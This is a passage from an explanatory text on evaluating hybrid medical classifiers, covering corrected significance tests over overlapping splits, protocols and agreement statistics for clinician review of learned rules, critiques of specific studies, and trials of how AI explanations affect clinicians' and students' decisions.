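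The confidence reported for patient2 is stranger because it is 0.01 for the predicted label, and the more probable of two labels must have a probability of at least 0.5. The program may have obtained the label and the probability by different procedures. A support vector machine takes the label from the sign of a score, while the probability comes from a sigmoid curve fitted separately by cross-validation. scikit-learn's *1.4. Support Vector Machines* warns that the two can disagree, so a patient may get the label "disease" with a disease probability below 0.5.

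The program may instead have always recorded the probability of one particular label. A value of 0.01 would then mean that the model gave a 99 percent probability to the other label, which it predicted. The rules would have overridden one of the model's most confident predictions, and they would do the same for nearly everyone given that label. An evaluator could tell the two explanations apart by printing both probabilities next to the predicted label for every override.

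Newer software makes the first kind of mismatch less likely. scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026) advises users to replace the built-in probability option for support vector machines with the library's general calibration tool, which predicts whichever label has the higher probability. The developers' stated reason is that the old option is unsafe when one program runs it in several parallel threads, not that its labels and probabilities can disagree.

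### Which of the accuracy gains are significant

Wielinga and Heyninck compared each hybrid with its statistical model by a paired t-test over ten random splits. The test takes the difference in accuracy on each split and divides the average difference by an estimate of its uncertainty:

t = average difference ÷ √(s² × 1/n)

Here s² is the variance of the differences and n is the number of splits. With ten splits, a t above 2.26 or below −2.26 is significant at the 5 percent level.

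The formula assumes the ten differences are independent, but the splits reuse the same patients. Each of the 400 kidney patients appears in two of the ten test sets on average, so the 14 or so extra correct labels that produced the kidney gain may come from only about seven people. The training sets overlap too, so the models and rules learned from them are similar. If the dataset happens to suit the hybrid, it will tend to do better on all ten splits.

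More splits make this worse because they raise the t statistic without adding any new data. If the average gain and the standard deviation of the differences are both 1.5 percentage points, ten splits give a t of 3.2, and 100 splits of the same patients give a t of 10.

Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed a correction that adds a term for the overlap:

corrected t = average difference ÷ √(s² × (1/n + n_test/n_train))

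The last fraction is the number of test patients divided by the number of training patients. It is 0.25 for an 80–20 split, no matter how many times one repeats the split. In the example, the corrected t increases only from 1.7 with ten splits to 2.0 with 100.

A worked example in the scikit-learn documentation compares two support vector machines on 100 overlapping test sets, with average scores of 0.94 and 0.93. The ordinary test gives p = 0.005, which looks like strong evidence that the first is better, but the corrected test gives p = 0.227.

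For ten 80–20 splits, the correction multiplies every published t by

√(0.1 ÷ 0.35) = 0.53.

A published t must therefore be above 4.2, or below −4.2, to remain significant. The last column of this table is the author's calculation from Wielinga and Heyninck's published t values and does not appear in their paper:

| Effect of adding the rules | Pairings, ordinary t-test | Pairings, corrected t-test |
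|---|---|---|
| Significant gain in accuracy | 6 | 2 |
| Significant loss in accuracy | 2 | 0 |
| No significant difference | 12 | 18 |

Only the support vector machines' gains on the autism and Ecoli data remain significant. The gain on the kidney data and the random forest's loss of accuracy on the breast cancer data are no longer significant.

The correction is approximate because it assumes a particular amount of correlation between the splits, which nobody can measure reliably from a single dataset. It can also hide small real effects. A nonsignificant result does not show that the hybrid and the model are equally good. In the example from scikit-learn, a Bayesian version of the same test still gives a 77 percent chance that the first machine is better. The four gains that are no longer significant after the correction may be real, but ten overlapping splits are too little evidence to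 show it.

### The two gains that remain

The gain on the Ecoli dataset is not evidence about patients, because the dataset describes proteins. The autism dataset describes people, but the gain there is over a support vector machine that hardly worked. Its accuracy and F-score match those of a program that ignores people's answers and labels everyone "no autism". Such a program is right about 73 percent of the time, because 515 of the 704 people in the dataset have that label.

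Poorly prepared data is one possible cause. The scikit-learn documentation strongly recommends putting all measurements on a similar scale before training a support vector machine, because those with large values can otherwise dominate. For instance, age in years can outweigh yes-or-no answers coded as 1 and 0. If Wielinga and Heyninck skipped this step, the rules might not have improved on a support vector machine trained with scaled data.

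The mismatch between labels and probabilities could also have produced the gain. If a support vector machine gives everyone the same label, its scores all lie on one side of zero, but the separately fitted curve can still convert them into widely different probabilities. A person who very probably has autism could then be labeled "no autism" even though that label has a probability of only 0.01. The hybrid would send that person to the rules, which might well correct the label. However, switching to the more probable label would have made the same correction without the rules.

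To test whether the rules improve the autism model, an evaluator would retrain it on scaled data, derive its labels from its predicted probabilities, and repeat the comparison with and without the rules. If most of the gain seen with the rules disappeared, it came from a badly configured model. If the gain remained, it would be the first solid evidence in these results that the rules improve a medical classifier.

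## Having clinicians review the rules

A rule can pass every test on patient data and still be dangerous to use. In a well-known case, a program trained on the records of pneumonia patients learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often than others, but *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to effective treatment. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they admitted these patients directly to intensive care.

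Such a rule would probably be precise on held-out patients and reappear after retraining, because all the records reflect the same treatment. But a hospital that used it to decide who needs intensive care would withhold the treatment that had kept these patients alive. The researchers noticed the problem because one of their models consisted of rules that people could read.

Whether clinicians catch even an obvious fault like this depends on how the question is worded. A doctor might correctly agree that pneumonia patients with asthma die less often at this hospital, but would disagree that such patients can safely have less treatment. A review therefore needs a protocol that sets in advance the question, the material and how the answers will be handled.

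### Who reviews, and what they see

The reviewers should include people who would act on the rules and people who know how the data were produced. Digitale and colleagues surveyed 12 senior physicians, 7 physicians in specialist training, 4 nurses and 2 respiratory therapists, all from children's intensive care. *Development and validation of data quality rules in administrative health data* (Peng, Lee and colleagues, 2020) deals with rules about which diagnosis codes tend to occur together in hospital records. Its panel had five physicians and two coding specialists, because a pair of codes can reflect coding habits rather than disease.

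Reviewers need the complete rule, including units, cut-offs and every exception. It also helps to show them typical values for comparison. Digitale and colleagues used screens that showed the median and range of each measurement for the patients a rule covers, next to the same figures for all patients.

Someone should check this material before the review starts. In *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*, three physicians rated 50 explanations from a program that, because of a calculation error, listed sodium as raising the risk of death in almost every patient, whatever the sodium level. A low rating for such an explanation might reflect the faulty display, and the evaluator would learn little about the model from it. Peng and colleagues first tested their review on five rules and discussed any misunderstandings, which is an easy way to catch such problems.

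Reviewers should give their own answers before they see the model's label, the rule's accuracy or each other's answers. In *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients*, Trojan, Laurenzi and colleagues (2024) instead showed two oncologists seven rules along with their precision and recall. A program had learned the rules, which predicted unplanned medical visits from symptoms that patients had entered in an app. The oncologists judged six of the seven reasonable and useful. Yet when the researchers learned rules from 85 percent of the data and tested them on the rest, only 6 of 128 alarms were correct, a precision of about 5 percent. We can't tell how much the displayed figures influenced the oncologists, because nobody rated the rules without seeing those figures.

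The oncologists did make good use of what they saw. For one rule, they suggested an additional condition (nausea, fatigue or pain), which raised precision and lowered recall when tested on the data. It therefore seems best to collect blind ratings first, then reveal the figures and ask for improvements.

Lella, Nabi and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural networks for networked analysis of gestational diabetes risk factors*, had clinicians review ranked risk factors without telling them which model had ranked the factors or which category it had predicted. A majority of two out of three settled each case. The new model's factors matched the clinicians' in 82 percent of cases, compared with 65 to 75 percent for three other models. Blinding makes this comparison fairer, since reviewers could not favour the new model. However, they rated lists of risk factors, not rules. The paper also gives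 the number of reviewers as three in one place and five in another.

### Wording the question

It is better to ask reviewers for an estimate that the evaluator can compare with data than to ask whether a rule is reasonable, because a reviewer can nearly always think of some reason to call a rule reasonable. In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) asked clinicians how belonging to the group a rule describes would change a patient's risk of death. The clinicians answered on a five-point scale from "highly decrease" to "highly increase", with "no effect" in the middle.

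Each question should cover one thing. Peng and colleagues asked their panel to rate on a nine-point scale whether a rule captured a meaningful clinical association and thus how suitable it was for checking data quality. An association can be real but useless for checking data, so a middling score is hard to interpret. Peng and colleagues did offer "unknown" as a separate answer. Without that option, a reviewer with no opinion has to choose something like "no effect", which is a definite medical claim.

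To catch rules like the one about asthma, the evaluator also has to ask clinicians whether a rule is safe to act on, for example, "Would it be safe to give this patient less care for this reason?"

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of approval is the content validity index:

index = reviewers who approve the rule ÷ all reviewers

If nine of ten physicians approve a rule, the index is 0.9, but ten is a small sample. The Wilson interval runs from 0.60 to 0.98, so a larger group of similar physicians might approve the rule at a much lower rate.

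The index also doesn't account for lenient reviewers. Suppose each of ten reviewers approves 80 percent of rules regardless of quality. A worthless rule then has a 68 percent chance of getting at least eight approvals and a 38 percent chance of getting at least nine. An evaluator can measure leniency by mixing in rules with the label reversed and counting how many of these the reviewers approve.

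Kappa measures how far reviewers agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa compares two reviewers, and Fleiss' kappa handles more. Both can be low despite high agreement when nearly all answers are the same. Suppose two doctors each approve 95 of 100 rules, but no rule is rejected by both. They agree on 90 rules, so their observed agreement is 0.90. The agreement expected by chance is 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905, so kappa is −0.05.

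Gwet's AC1 uses a different formula for chance agreement, which gives 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095 in this example and an AC1 of 0.89. Both figures are correct, because the doctors agree about most rules but not at all about which ones are bad. Since the review is meant to find the bad rules, an evaluator should report both statistics and the number of rules each reviewer rejected.

The counts matter because reviewers can differ widely. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, three emergency specialists judged the same 117 patient records. The highest estimate of how many catheters were inappropriate was 30 times the lowest.

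High agreement can be uninformative too. In *AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder*, clinicians rated exposure hierarchies, which are graded lists of feared situations for use in therapy. At least 95 percent of the ratings on every scale were 4 or 5 out of 5, and agreement on a version of AC1 for ordered scales was between 0.86 and 0.98. With so few low ratings, we can't tell from these figures whether the clinicians would have agreed about a bad list.

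### When experts disagree

Clinicians' agreement about learned rules has sometimes been barely better than chance. Ageno, Català and Pons (2023), in *Acquisition of temporal patterns from electronic health records*, mined the records of 320 patients for sequences such as "fever, then shortness of breath, then a neurological symptom". Three experienced primary care physicians rated whether each sequence was correct and whether it was relevant. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.11 and 0.12 on correctness for two sets of rules, and 0.04 and 0.002 on relevance. The physicians complained that the diagnosis codes were too general, which suggests that vague rules contributed to the disagreement.

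Grouping the reviewers' answers differently can change the result. Bresso, Monnin and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating ADR mechanisms with Explainable AI*, learned rules that identify drugs causing liver or skin damage. They asked three experts in pharmacy and pharmacology whether each feature in the rules might explain the damage. Agreement between the experts (kappa) was 0.26 with "yes", "maybe" and "no" as separate answers, and 0.70 with "yes" and "maybe" combined. All three experts answered "yes" or "maybe" for 8 of 11 liver damage features and 5 of 13 skin damage features, but all three answered "yes" for only three features in total. The evaluator should decide before the review whether "maybe" counts as approval.

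It also helps to record how sure the reviewers are. In *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment*, clinicians judged the risk of suicide from invented journal entries. Kappa was 0.12 for entries where their average confidence was low, 0.63 where it was moderate and 1.0 where it was high. Confidence ratings help distinguish a real dispute between two sure reviewers from a disagreement between two unsure ones, who may simply lack information.

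Discussion can resolve disagreements between clinicians, but it can also hide them. Ageno and colleagues' three physicians rated the sequences separately and then met to agree on ratings. For the sequence that starts with fever, one physician had seen no relationship, another had seen a clear one, and the third had suggested that fever and lack of oxygen might cause neurological problems. They agreed on "partially correct" and "relevant and known". Some of the separate ratings had marked sequences as relevant but previously unknown, but the physicians kept none of these ratings after the discussion. A reader who saw only the agreed ratings would not know how much the physicians had disagreed, or that some of them had seen possible discoveries.

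Peng and colleagues used a more careful procedure, a modified Delphi process, in which experts rate separately over several rounds before they meet. They counted the panel as agreeing on a rule if at least four of the five physicians put it in the same third of the nine-point scale and neither coding specialist objected. After two rounds of separate ratings, the panel met for two days to discuss the remaining rules and rate them again. It was clearly selective, keeping only 388 of 974 rules that used broad diagnosis codes and 275 of 821 that used more detailed ones. An evaluator who follows this procedure should still publish the separate ratings next to the final decisions.

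### Using disagreement to find errors in the data

In expert-augmented machine learning, the evaluator also compares clinicians' ratings with what happened to patients and investigates the rules where the two differ most. Gennatas and colleagues introduced the method using data from 24,508 intensive care patients. They used RuleFit to predict death in hospital from 17 measurements, which produced 126 weighted rules. Fifteen clinicians rated the risk for each rule without seeing the actual death rates. Rating the rules took them 41 minutes on average.

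The researchers then ranked the rules twice from lowest to highest risk, by the death rate among the patients each rule covers and by the clinicians' average rating:

rank difference = rank by death rate − rank by clinicians' rating

If a rule ranks 20th by death rate and 69th by the clinicians' rating, its rank difference is −49, which means the clinicians considered the patients it covers much sicker than the data suggest. The paper's methods section gives the subtraction in the opposite order, but the published values match the order used here. The researchers examined the six rules with the most negative differences and the six with the most positive.

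One rule with a difference of −43 covered patients with very low scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how well a person responds to speech and touch. A very low score normally indicates a deep coma, so the clinicians expected many deaths. But the dataset also gave the lowest score to patients with a breathing tube, whose responses nobody could test. This mixed comatose patients with people who merely had a tube. Among the 1,236 patients with a score below 8 and no tube, 28 percent died, compared with 19 percent of the 6,493 with a tube.

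Two other rules covered patients with a high oxygen ratio, which compares the oxygen in the blood with the oxygen in the air a patient breathes. A high ratio is a good sign, so the clinicians expected few deaths, but the data showed more, this time because of missing values. The ratio was missing for 54 percent of patients and had been replaced with the average, 332.6. The cut-offs in the two rules were about 337 and 342, just above that average, so the rules covered only patients with a real measurement. About 60 percent of those patients had a breathing tube. Above the lower cut-off, 13 percent of patients with a tube died, against 4.6 percent of those without one, so the clinicians were right about the patients without a tube.

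Both problems would have been hard to find by checking the model's accuracy on held-out patients, because those patients' records contained the same codes and filled-in values.

A large rank difference does not show whether the clinicians are wrong, though. They gave too little weight to high levels of urea and bilirubin in the blood, which other research had already linked to death. Gennatas and colleagues also conclude that the clinicians overestimated the danger of old age in two rules, but that conclusion is less certain. The median oxygen ratio in both rules is 332.6, the value used to fill in missing measurements, so many of the patients probably had no measurement. Patients without one rarely had a breathing tube, which may partly explain why fewer of them died than the clinicians expected.

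The researchers also tested whether the ratings could improve predictions. Discarding the disputed rules made predictions worse for held-out patients from the same dataset but better in a later release, both for the same patients after the database managers had recoded their records and for new patients from the following four years. Performance fell when the researchers discarded too many rules, leaving only the 53 least disputed. The clinicians' knowledge seems to help when the data change, but all the patients came from one hospital, and the researchers had no separate dataset for deciding how many rules to discard.

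### The same method in children's intensive care

Digitale and colleagues applied the method to children on ventilators. Their model predicts whether doctors will successfully remove a child's breathing tube 12 hours later, where success means that the child does not need it again within 48 hours. The 25 clinicians rated 46 rules in about 20 minutes.

To allow for disagreement among the clinicians, the researchers divided each rank difference by the standard deviation of the ratings:

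| Rank by data | Rank by clinicians | Rank difference | Standard deviation of ratings | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 32 | −15 | 0.41 | −36.7 |
| 11 | 33 | −22 | 1.06 | −20.8 |

A high rank here means a good chance of success. The rule in the first row has the smaller rank difference but the larger adjusted difference, because the clinicians largely agreed about it. The adjustment is meant to give more weight to a panel whose members agree.

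But the rule in the first row also shows a weakness of the adjustment. Most clinicians answered that the rule made no difference to the chance of success. They may have known it was irrelevant, or they may have had no opinion and chosen the middle answer. The survey had no "don't know" option, so we cannot tell which.

The next table compares the original model with the best version after the review, which left out the three most disputed rules. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen non-success. The researchers report intervals only for the differences.

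| Test patients | AUC, all rules | AUC, three rules removed | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same unit as the training data | 0.817 | 0.814 | −0.003 (−0.009 to 0.003) |
| Another hospital's unit | 0.791 | 0.799 | 0.007 (0.002 to 0.013) |

As in the first study, the ratings helped only with data unlike the training data. The gain was tiny, and Digitale and colleagues consider it unlikely to matter clinically. The reported gain may also be slightly too high, because they compared seven versions on the test patients and had no other data for choosing among them. The two hospitals belong to the same academic health system, so the test was not very hard.

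The most disputed rule covered children who had been on the ventilator for only 12 hours, were a little less sedated than average, and had no chart entry ruling out a trial of breathing on their own. In the training data, none of these children were successfully taken off the ventilator 12 hours later, so the rule ranked lowest of the 46. The clinicians ranked it 43rd from the bottom. Digitale and colleagues suspect that the clinicians misread it. A child whom doctors consider ready after 12 hours probably has healthy lungs and a good chance of success. But the rule covers any such child still on a ventilator at 12 hours, ready or not, and most children needed one for days.

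The clinicians' prediction for this group fits the other data better. The success rate was 0.2 among the test patients from the same unit and 0.4 at the other hospital. The study covers 1,089 successful removals and 56,378 four-hour periods. If each success counts in about one period, the average rate is only about 0.02, and these children did much better than average, as the clinicians had predicted. The rate of zero in the training data may therefore have been due to chance. The clinicians' ratings of children with very long ventilation may be a more convincing example of error, since they seem to have treated a long time on the ventilator as a worse sign than it was.

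The reviewers in this study were not fully independent of the data, because they all worked in the units that supplied it. Digitale and colleagues acknowledge that their model mainly predicts when clinicians choose to remove the tube. Some of the reviewers' agreement with the model may therefore mean only that they recognised their own habits.

### A COVID-19 rule base that ten physicians approved

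*Designing an explainable algorithm based on XGBoost and genetic algorithm* (Abkar, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2026) includes only rules that physicians approved. Its XGBoost model predicts whether a COVID-19 patient needs to go to hospital. Separately, a search program produced 80 short rules from a random forest, and ten physicians reviewed them. The paper prints a table of the 40 that passed, 20 for each label, with their approval scores. Readers can check this table against the rest of the paper without medical knowledge.

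The printed approval scores do not fit the paper's formula. Abkar and colleagues define the score as the content validity index, the number of physicians who call a rule "essential" or "desirable" divided by ten, so every score should be a multiple of 0.1. Only 5 of the 40 printed scores are, all of them 0.9. Rule R1, for example, has a score of 0.94 and R2 has 0.86. Averaging over several criteria could produce such values, but the paper does not describe any averaging of this kind.

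The paper also gives two pass marks, 0.79 in the description of the method and 0.85 in the abstract and results. With ten reviewers, the first requires eight approvals and the second nine.

Four rules have conditions that no patient in the study could meet, according to the paper's own table of measurements:

| Rule | Condition as printed | Range among the 1,278 patients | Share of patients covered, as printed |
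|---|---|---|---|
| R4 | D-dimer at least 4.2 | 0.22 to 3.9 | 23.5% |
| R22 | D-dimer at least 4.0 | 0.22 to 3.9 | 25.6% |
| R19 | Oxygen saturation at most 74.3 | 85.1 to 99.8 | 23.7% |
| R17 | White blood cells at least 11.4 | 3.1 to 10.4 | 26.5% |

D-dimer is a fragment of dissolved blood clots. None of the four rules should cover any patients, but each supposedly covers about a quarter of them. The search program works with measurements rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so someone may have used the wrong minimum and maximum to convert the cut-offs back.

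Other rules have the reverse problem. R28 labels a patient "not hospitalised" if oxygen saturation is at least 80.5 and the patient has muscle pain. Every patient meets the first condition, so the rule should cover everyone with muscle pain, which is 40 percent of patients. The printed coverage is 23.6 percent.

The accuracies are just as hard to believe. R11, which predicts hospitalisation, is reported to cover 27.6 percent of patients with 83.4 percent accuracy. That would be 353 patients, 294 of them hospitalised, but only 204 people in the whole study were hospitalised. Nearly all the other rules for hospitalisation also imply more hospitalised patients than the study had. The paper's formula suggests another reading, in which a rule covers only patients whose true outcome matches its label, but then every accuracy would be 100 percent by definition.

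Rules for different labels can also apply to the same person:

```
R11   hospitalised       if age >= 62.3 and fever and D-dimer <= 1.7
R30   not hospitalised   if age >= 65.5 and fever
```

A 70-year-old with a fever and a D-dimer of 1.0 meets the conditions of both R11 and R30, which have different labels. The physicians' printed scores are 0.89 for R11 and 0.94 for R30. The system searches only the rules for the label that XGBoost chose, so it fails the opposite-label check for this patient. Reviewers who see one rule at a time are unlikely to notice such a conflict. An evaluator should therefore have a program list all overlapping rules with different labels and show them to the reviewers in pairs.

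Some of the approved rules also make little medical sense. R22 labels patients with a very high D-dimer and few lymphocytes (a type of white blood cell) "not hospitalised", although Abkar and colleagues describe both as signs of severe disease. R12, whose approval score of 0.96 is one of the three highest, predicts hospitalisation for patients with an oxygen saturation of at least 88.4, a D-dimer of at most 1.8 and at least 19.1 percent lymphocytes. The study averages are 93.6, 1.02 and 28.9, so the rule describes a fairly typical patient, yet 84 percent of patients were not hospitalised.

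To show that their rules agree with other research, Abkar and colleagues quote two sensible ones. One predicts hospitalisation if C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, is at least 82.1 and oxygen saturation is at most 88.6. The other predicts it for patients aged 75.2 or over with breathlessness and diabetes. Neither is among the 40 rules in the table.

Either the physicians approved the rules as printed and overlooked impossible conditions and contradictions, or they saw different rules and their approval does not apply to the published ones. The original survey form and the individual ratings would show which happened, and the problem might only be a badly copied table. Abkar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure agreement between the physicians or test the system in a clinic.

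The number of approved rules can't be used to judge their quality either. The plan was to send physicians more rules until each of four groups had at least ten that passed, and the table has exactly ten in each. This procedure can fill the table no matter how many rules the physicians reject, so the paper should have reported how many they rejected.

### What approval establishes

A careful review can establish that clinicians find a rule plausible, and it may expose errors in the data and rules that would be dangerous in use. It is therefore worth doing, but it cannot show how often the rule is right. Before Trojan and colleagues trained their program, they asked a medical expert to write down when cancer patients would need an unplanned visit. The expert listed seven sensible combinations, such as weight gain with shortness of breath. When applied to the data, these combinations detected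 none of the 54 visits.

Clinicians' approval of a rule also doesn't show whether the rule produced the prediction. The ten physicians in the COVID-19 study judged rules from a random forest, but XGBoost made the predictions and might have used quite different information. Approval doesn't show whether the rules lead to better decisions either.

The same measurement can be the most important one for both clinicians and a model, even if they use it differently. Gennatas and colleagues found that the oxygen ratio had the most influence on clinicians' ratings and was also the most important measurement in a random forest that predicted deaths. The clinicians used it to judge how well the lungs were working, but the random forest used it largely as a proxy for whether a patient had a breathing tube. A clinician who saw "oxygen ratio" as the main reason for a prediction would probably have approved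 it.

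## Testing what explanations do to clinicians' understanding and decisions

Approving a rule on a questionnaire is different from using it to decide about a patient. A doctor may find an explanation clear and convincing and then follow it into a wrong diagnosis, so an evaluator also has to test what clinicians do with it. Studies of this kind measure up to four outcomes:

| Outcome | How to measure it |
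|---|---|
| Preference | Show the same case with several explanations and ask which one people would choose |
| Stated trust | Ask people whether they would rely on the system |
| Understanding | Ask people to predict the system's output for new patients, or to name the value that decided it |
| Quality of decisions | Assign people at random to see an explanation or not, and compare their decisions with the correct ones |

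An explanation that does well on one outcome may not do well on another. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared written explanations with heat maps in a clinical setting. According to a summary by Deep Paper, clinicians rated the written explanations higher for trust, transparency and understandability, but their diagnostic accuracy did not match those ratings when the AI was wrong.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A study can detect over-reliance only if some of its advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct advice, so anyone who followed it blindly would have had a perfect score. The researchers acknowledge this limitation.

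Understanding a hybrid classifier's output includes knowing whether a rule determined the label. Suppose the statistical model set the label "kidney disease" and a creatinine rule only agreed with it. An evaluator could ask clinicians whether the system would still give this label if creatinine were 1.0, then run the system to find the correct answer. Clinicians who think the rule determined the label will wrongly answer no.

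### Why clinicians liked some rules and rejected others

Yesmin and colleagues measured preference and stated trust for their pregnancy system. They showed 14 health professionals in Bangladesh three cases, each with three displays. One of the displays used SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the model's inputs. The table gives the number of people who preferred each display:

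| Display | Low-risk case | Medium-risk case | High-risk case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules, SHAP and clinical values | 11 | 11 | 8 |
| SHAP only | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Risk score with minimal context | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Participants preferred the display with rules in 30 of the 42 choices, or 71.4 percent. In 54.8 percent of their answers, they said they would trust the explanations in practice. Although they usually preferred the display with rules, its average clarity rating was only moderate in every case, close to 3 on a scale from 1 to 5.

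The 42 choices came from only 14 people, so they are not independent. If they were, the 95 percent interval for the preference would run from 56 to 83 percent. If each person's three answers mostly repeated one general opinion, the 42 choices would provide little more information than 14 would, and the interval would widen to about 45 to 88 percent. All 14 participants had less than five years of clinical experience.

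It is also unclear which part of the preferred display participants liked, because it added both fuzzy rules and clinical values to SHAP, and participants named the clinical values among its most useful features. The rules' score is only one of XGBoost's eight inputs, so the rules cannot fully explain its label. The survey had no question that could show whether participants understood this.

Other studies rely on ratings too. In *Fusion-Based Brain Tumor Classification Using Deep Learning and Explainable AI*, Filvantorkaman, Piri and colleagues (2025) added radiological rules to a network that classifies brain tumours. Five radiologists rated the usefulness of the explanations at 4.4 out of 5 on average. A rating like this cannot show whether the radiologists would have noticed a wrong diagnosis.

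In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, Jung, Zerlik and colleagues (2026) showed four physicians at a German university hospital mock-ups of a system that recommends ventilator settings. One screen gave a simplified "if-then" rule that approximated how the system had reached its recommendation. Three of the physicians found the rule easy to understand (the fourth gave no answer), but all four, including one who wrote "False security," considered it unsuitable for clinical work.

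The four physicians objected that the rule would make the system look simpler than it was, and that inexperienced staff might learn unvalidated medical rules from it. They also thought that a warning that the rule was only an approximation would take up more of the user's attention. They recommended removing the screen, so Jung and colleagues did not show it to the nurses in the study. All four had worked on the project and judged a mock-up without real patient data, so their verdict concerns the idea of simplified rules, not the quality of any particular ones.

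In a third study, the trouble was the display. Umbrico, Bologna and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, worked with 207 rules for predicting arm swelling after radiotherapy for breast cancer. Several rules can apply to the same patient, and each has 3.5 conditions on average. The researchers scored the measurements by how they occurred in the rules that applied, and grouped 79 model inputs into 29 clinical factors. They then asked 29 people to rate three displays for four patient profiles, on a scale from 1 to 5:

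| Display | Interpretability | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rules | 2.06 | 2.46 |
| Radar chart of factors | 3.45 | 3.33 |
| List of factors with percentages | 3.85 | 3.82 |

The participants included AI experts and others, but the researchers did not record whether any were clinicians. Scoring, grouping and layout changed together, so the study cannot show which of them helped.

The more readable displays were also slightly less faithful. Umbrico and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked measurements with other patients' values and recorded how far the predictor's support for its label fell. The average fall was 0.26 when their scoring method ranked the measurements, 0.30 when they ranked measurements by how often each occurred in the rules, and 0.04 when the order was random. The scoring method therefore still found influential measurements.

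The ventilation physicians' main objection, that rules oversimplify a model's hidden calculation, applies to rules that approximate a model but not to an override, where the rule itself sets the label. Their worry that junior staff will learn unvalidated rules applies to both. Displaying rules readably is also a problem for both, since a faithful rule with eight nested exceptions may be harder to read than the raw rules that people rated 2.06. Yesmin and colleagues' fuzzy rules are arguably also open to the physicians' main objection, but the people in Bangladesh rated them favourably. None of the three studies measured decisions, so we do not know which group's judgement would have been better for patients.

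### Rules as explanations in an insulin experiment

van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, tested understanding and decisions directly, with people who did not have diabetes but imagined that they did. A program advised them on insulin doses. One group saw rules, for example that the program advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees and would have advised a normal dose above 30. A second group saw similar past situations, and a third saw no explanation.

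In the first experiment, 45 people studied the program's advice, then predicted it for 30 new situations and named the factor that would decide it. The rules helped people name the factor but not predict the advice. People who saw rules were also more confident that they understood the program than people who saw no explanations. Across all participants, however, this confidence had practically no correlation with correct predictions (r = −0.007).

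The second experiment, with 45 new participants, used advice that was right two-thirds of the time. Participants first made 18 decisions with feedback, so they could learn when the program failed, and then made 30 test decisions. Those who saw rules followed the advice more often than those without explanations, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate.

The evidence that rules made people follow the advice is fragile. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.049), and only after van der Waa and colleagues excluded one person in the rule group who followed just a third of the advice. They report that this affected the result. The examples had a clearer effect in the same direction (p < 0.001).

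### Trials with clinicians and medical students

Jabbour and colleagues published a much larger trial in *JAMA* in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, it included 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states, who judged nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. Random assignment determined whether they saw explanations with the AI's predictions.

Without AI, 73 percent of clinicians' diagnoses were correct. HealthDay (2023) reports that a standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them, but this difference was not significant.

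The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the biased model's explanations exposed its flaw by highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians could still be fooled, which casts serious doubt on the hope that doctors will reject a prediction once they see a bad reason for it. A written rule such as "low bone density, therefore pneumonia" might be easier to reject than a highlighted feature, but the trial did not test one.

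Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, found that explanations could do harm. They gave 257 Chinese medical students 15 cases each and asked them to divide 100 percentage points among five possible medications, before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The advice was right 73 percent of the time. Half the students also saw GPT-4o's written explanation.

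Explanations raised students' accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The advice was right in 73 percent of cases, so the average gain was 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9, or 3.3 points. If the two effects stayed the same, explanations would help on average whenever more than 44 percent of the advice was right. Students who were competent and suitably unsure gained only 3.6 points when the advice was right and lost 12.4 when it was wrong, so explanations would help them on average only if more than about 78 percent of the advice was right.

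Showing probabilities, such as "70% medication B, 30% medication A", did not make the students more careful. Explanations of wrong advice lowered accuracy by 6.6 points with this format and by 3.1 points when the program named only one medication.

These results matter for a hybrid with a confidence threshold because the rules set the label only when the model is unsure. In the 20 invented override cases, the rules were right 65 percent of the time. Based on Khanna and colleagues' figures, explanations in those cases would still raise average accuracy by about 2.4 points, but would lower it by about 2 points for the competent, unsure students. The figures come from explanations that a language model wrote in fluent text, and a terse rule may well be less persuasive. Khanna and colleagues sometimes call their participants physicians, but all were students.

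Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) report a similar imbalance among 111 medical students in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. Misleading explanations significantly lowered the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

Experienced clinicians may be less easily misled by bad explanations. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) describes a study in which primary care physicians and lay people diagnosed skin disease with AI help. Incorrect assistance did not mislead the physicians, who did best when they saw only the prediction. The lay people deferred to the AI, most of all when a language model explained the AI's output.

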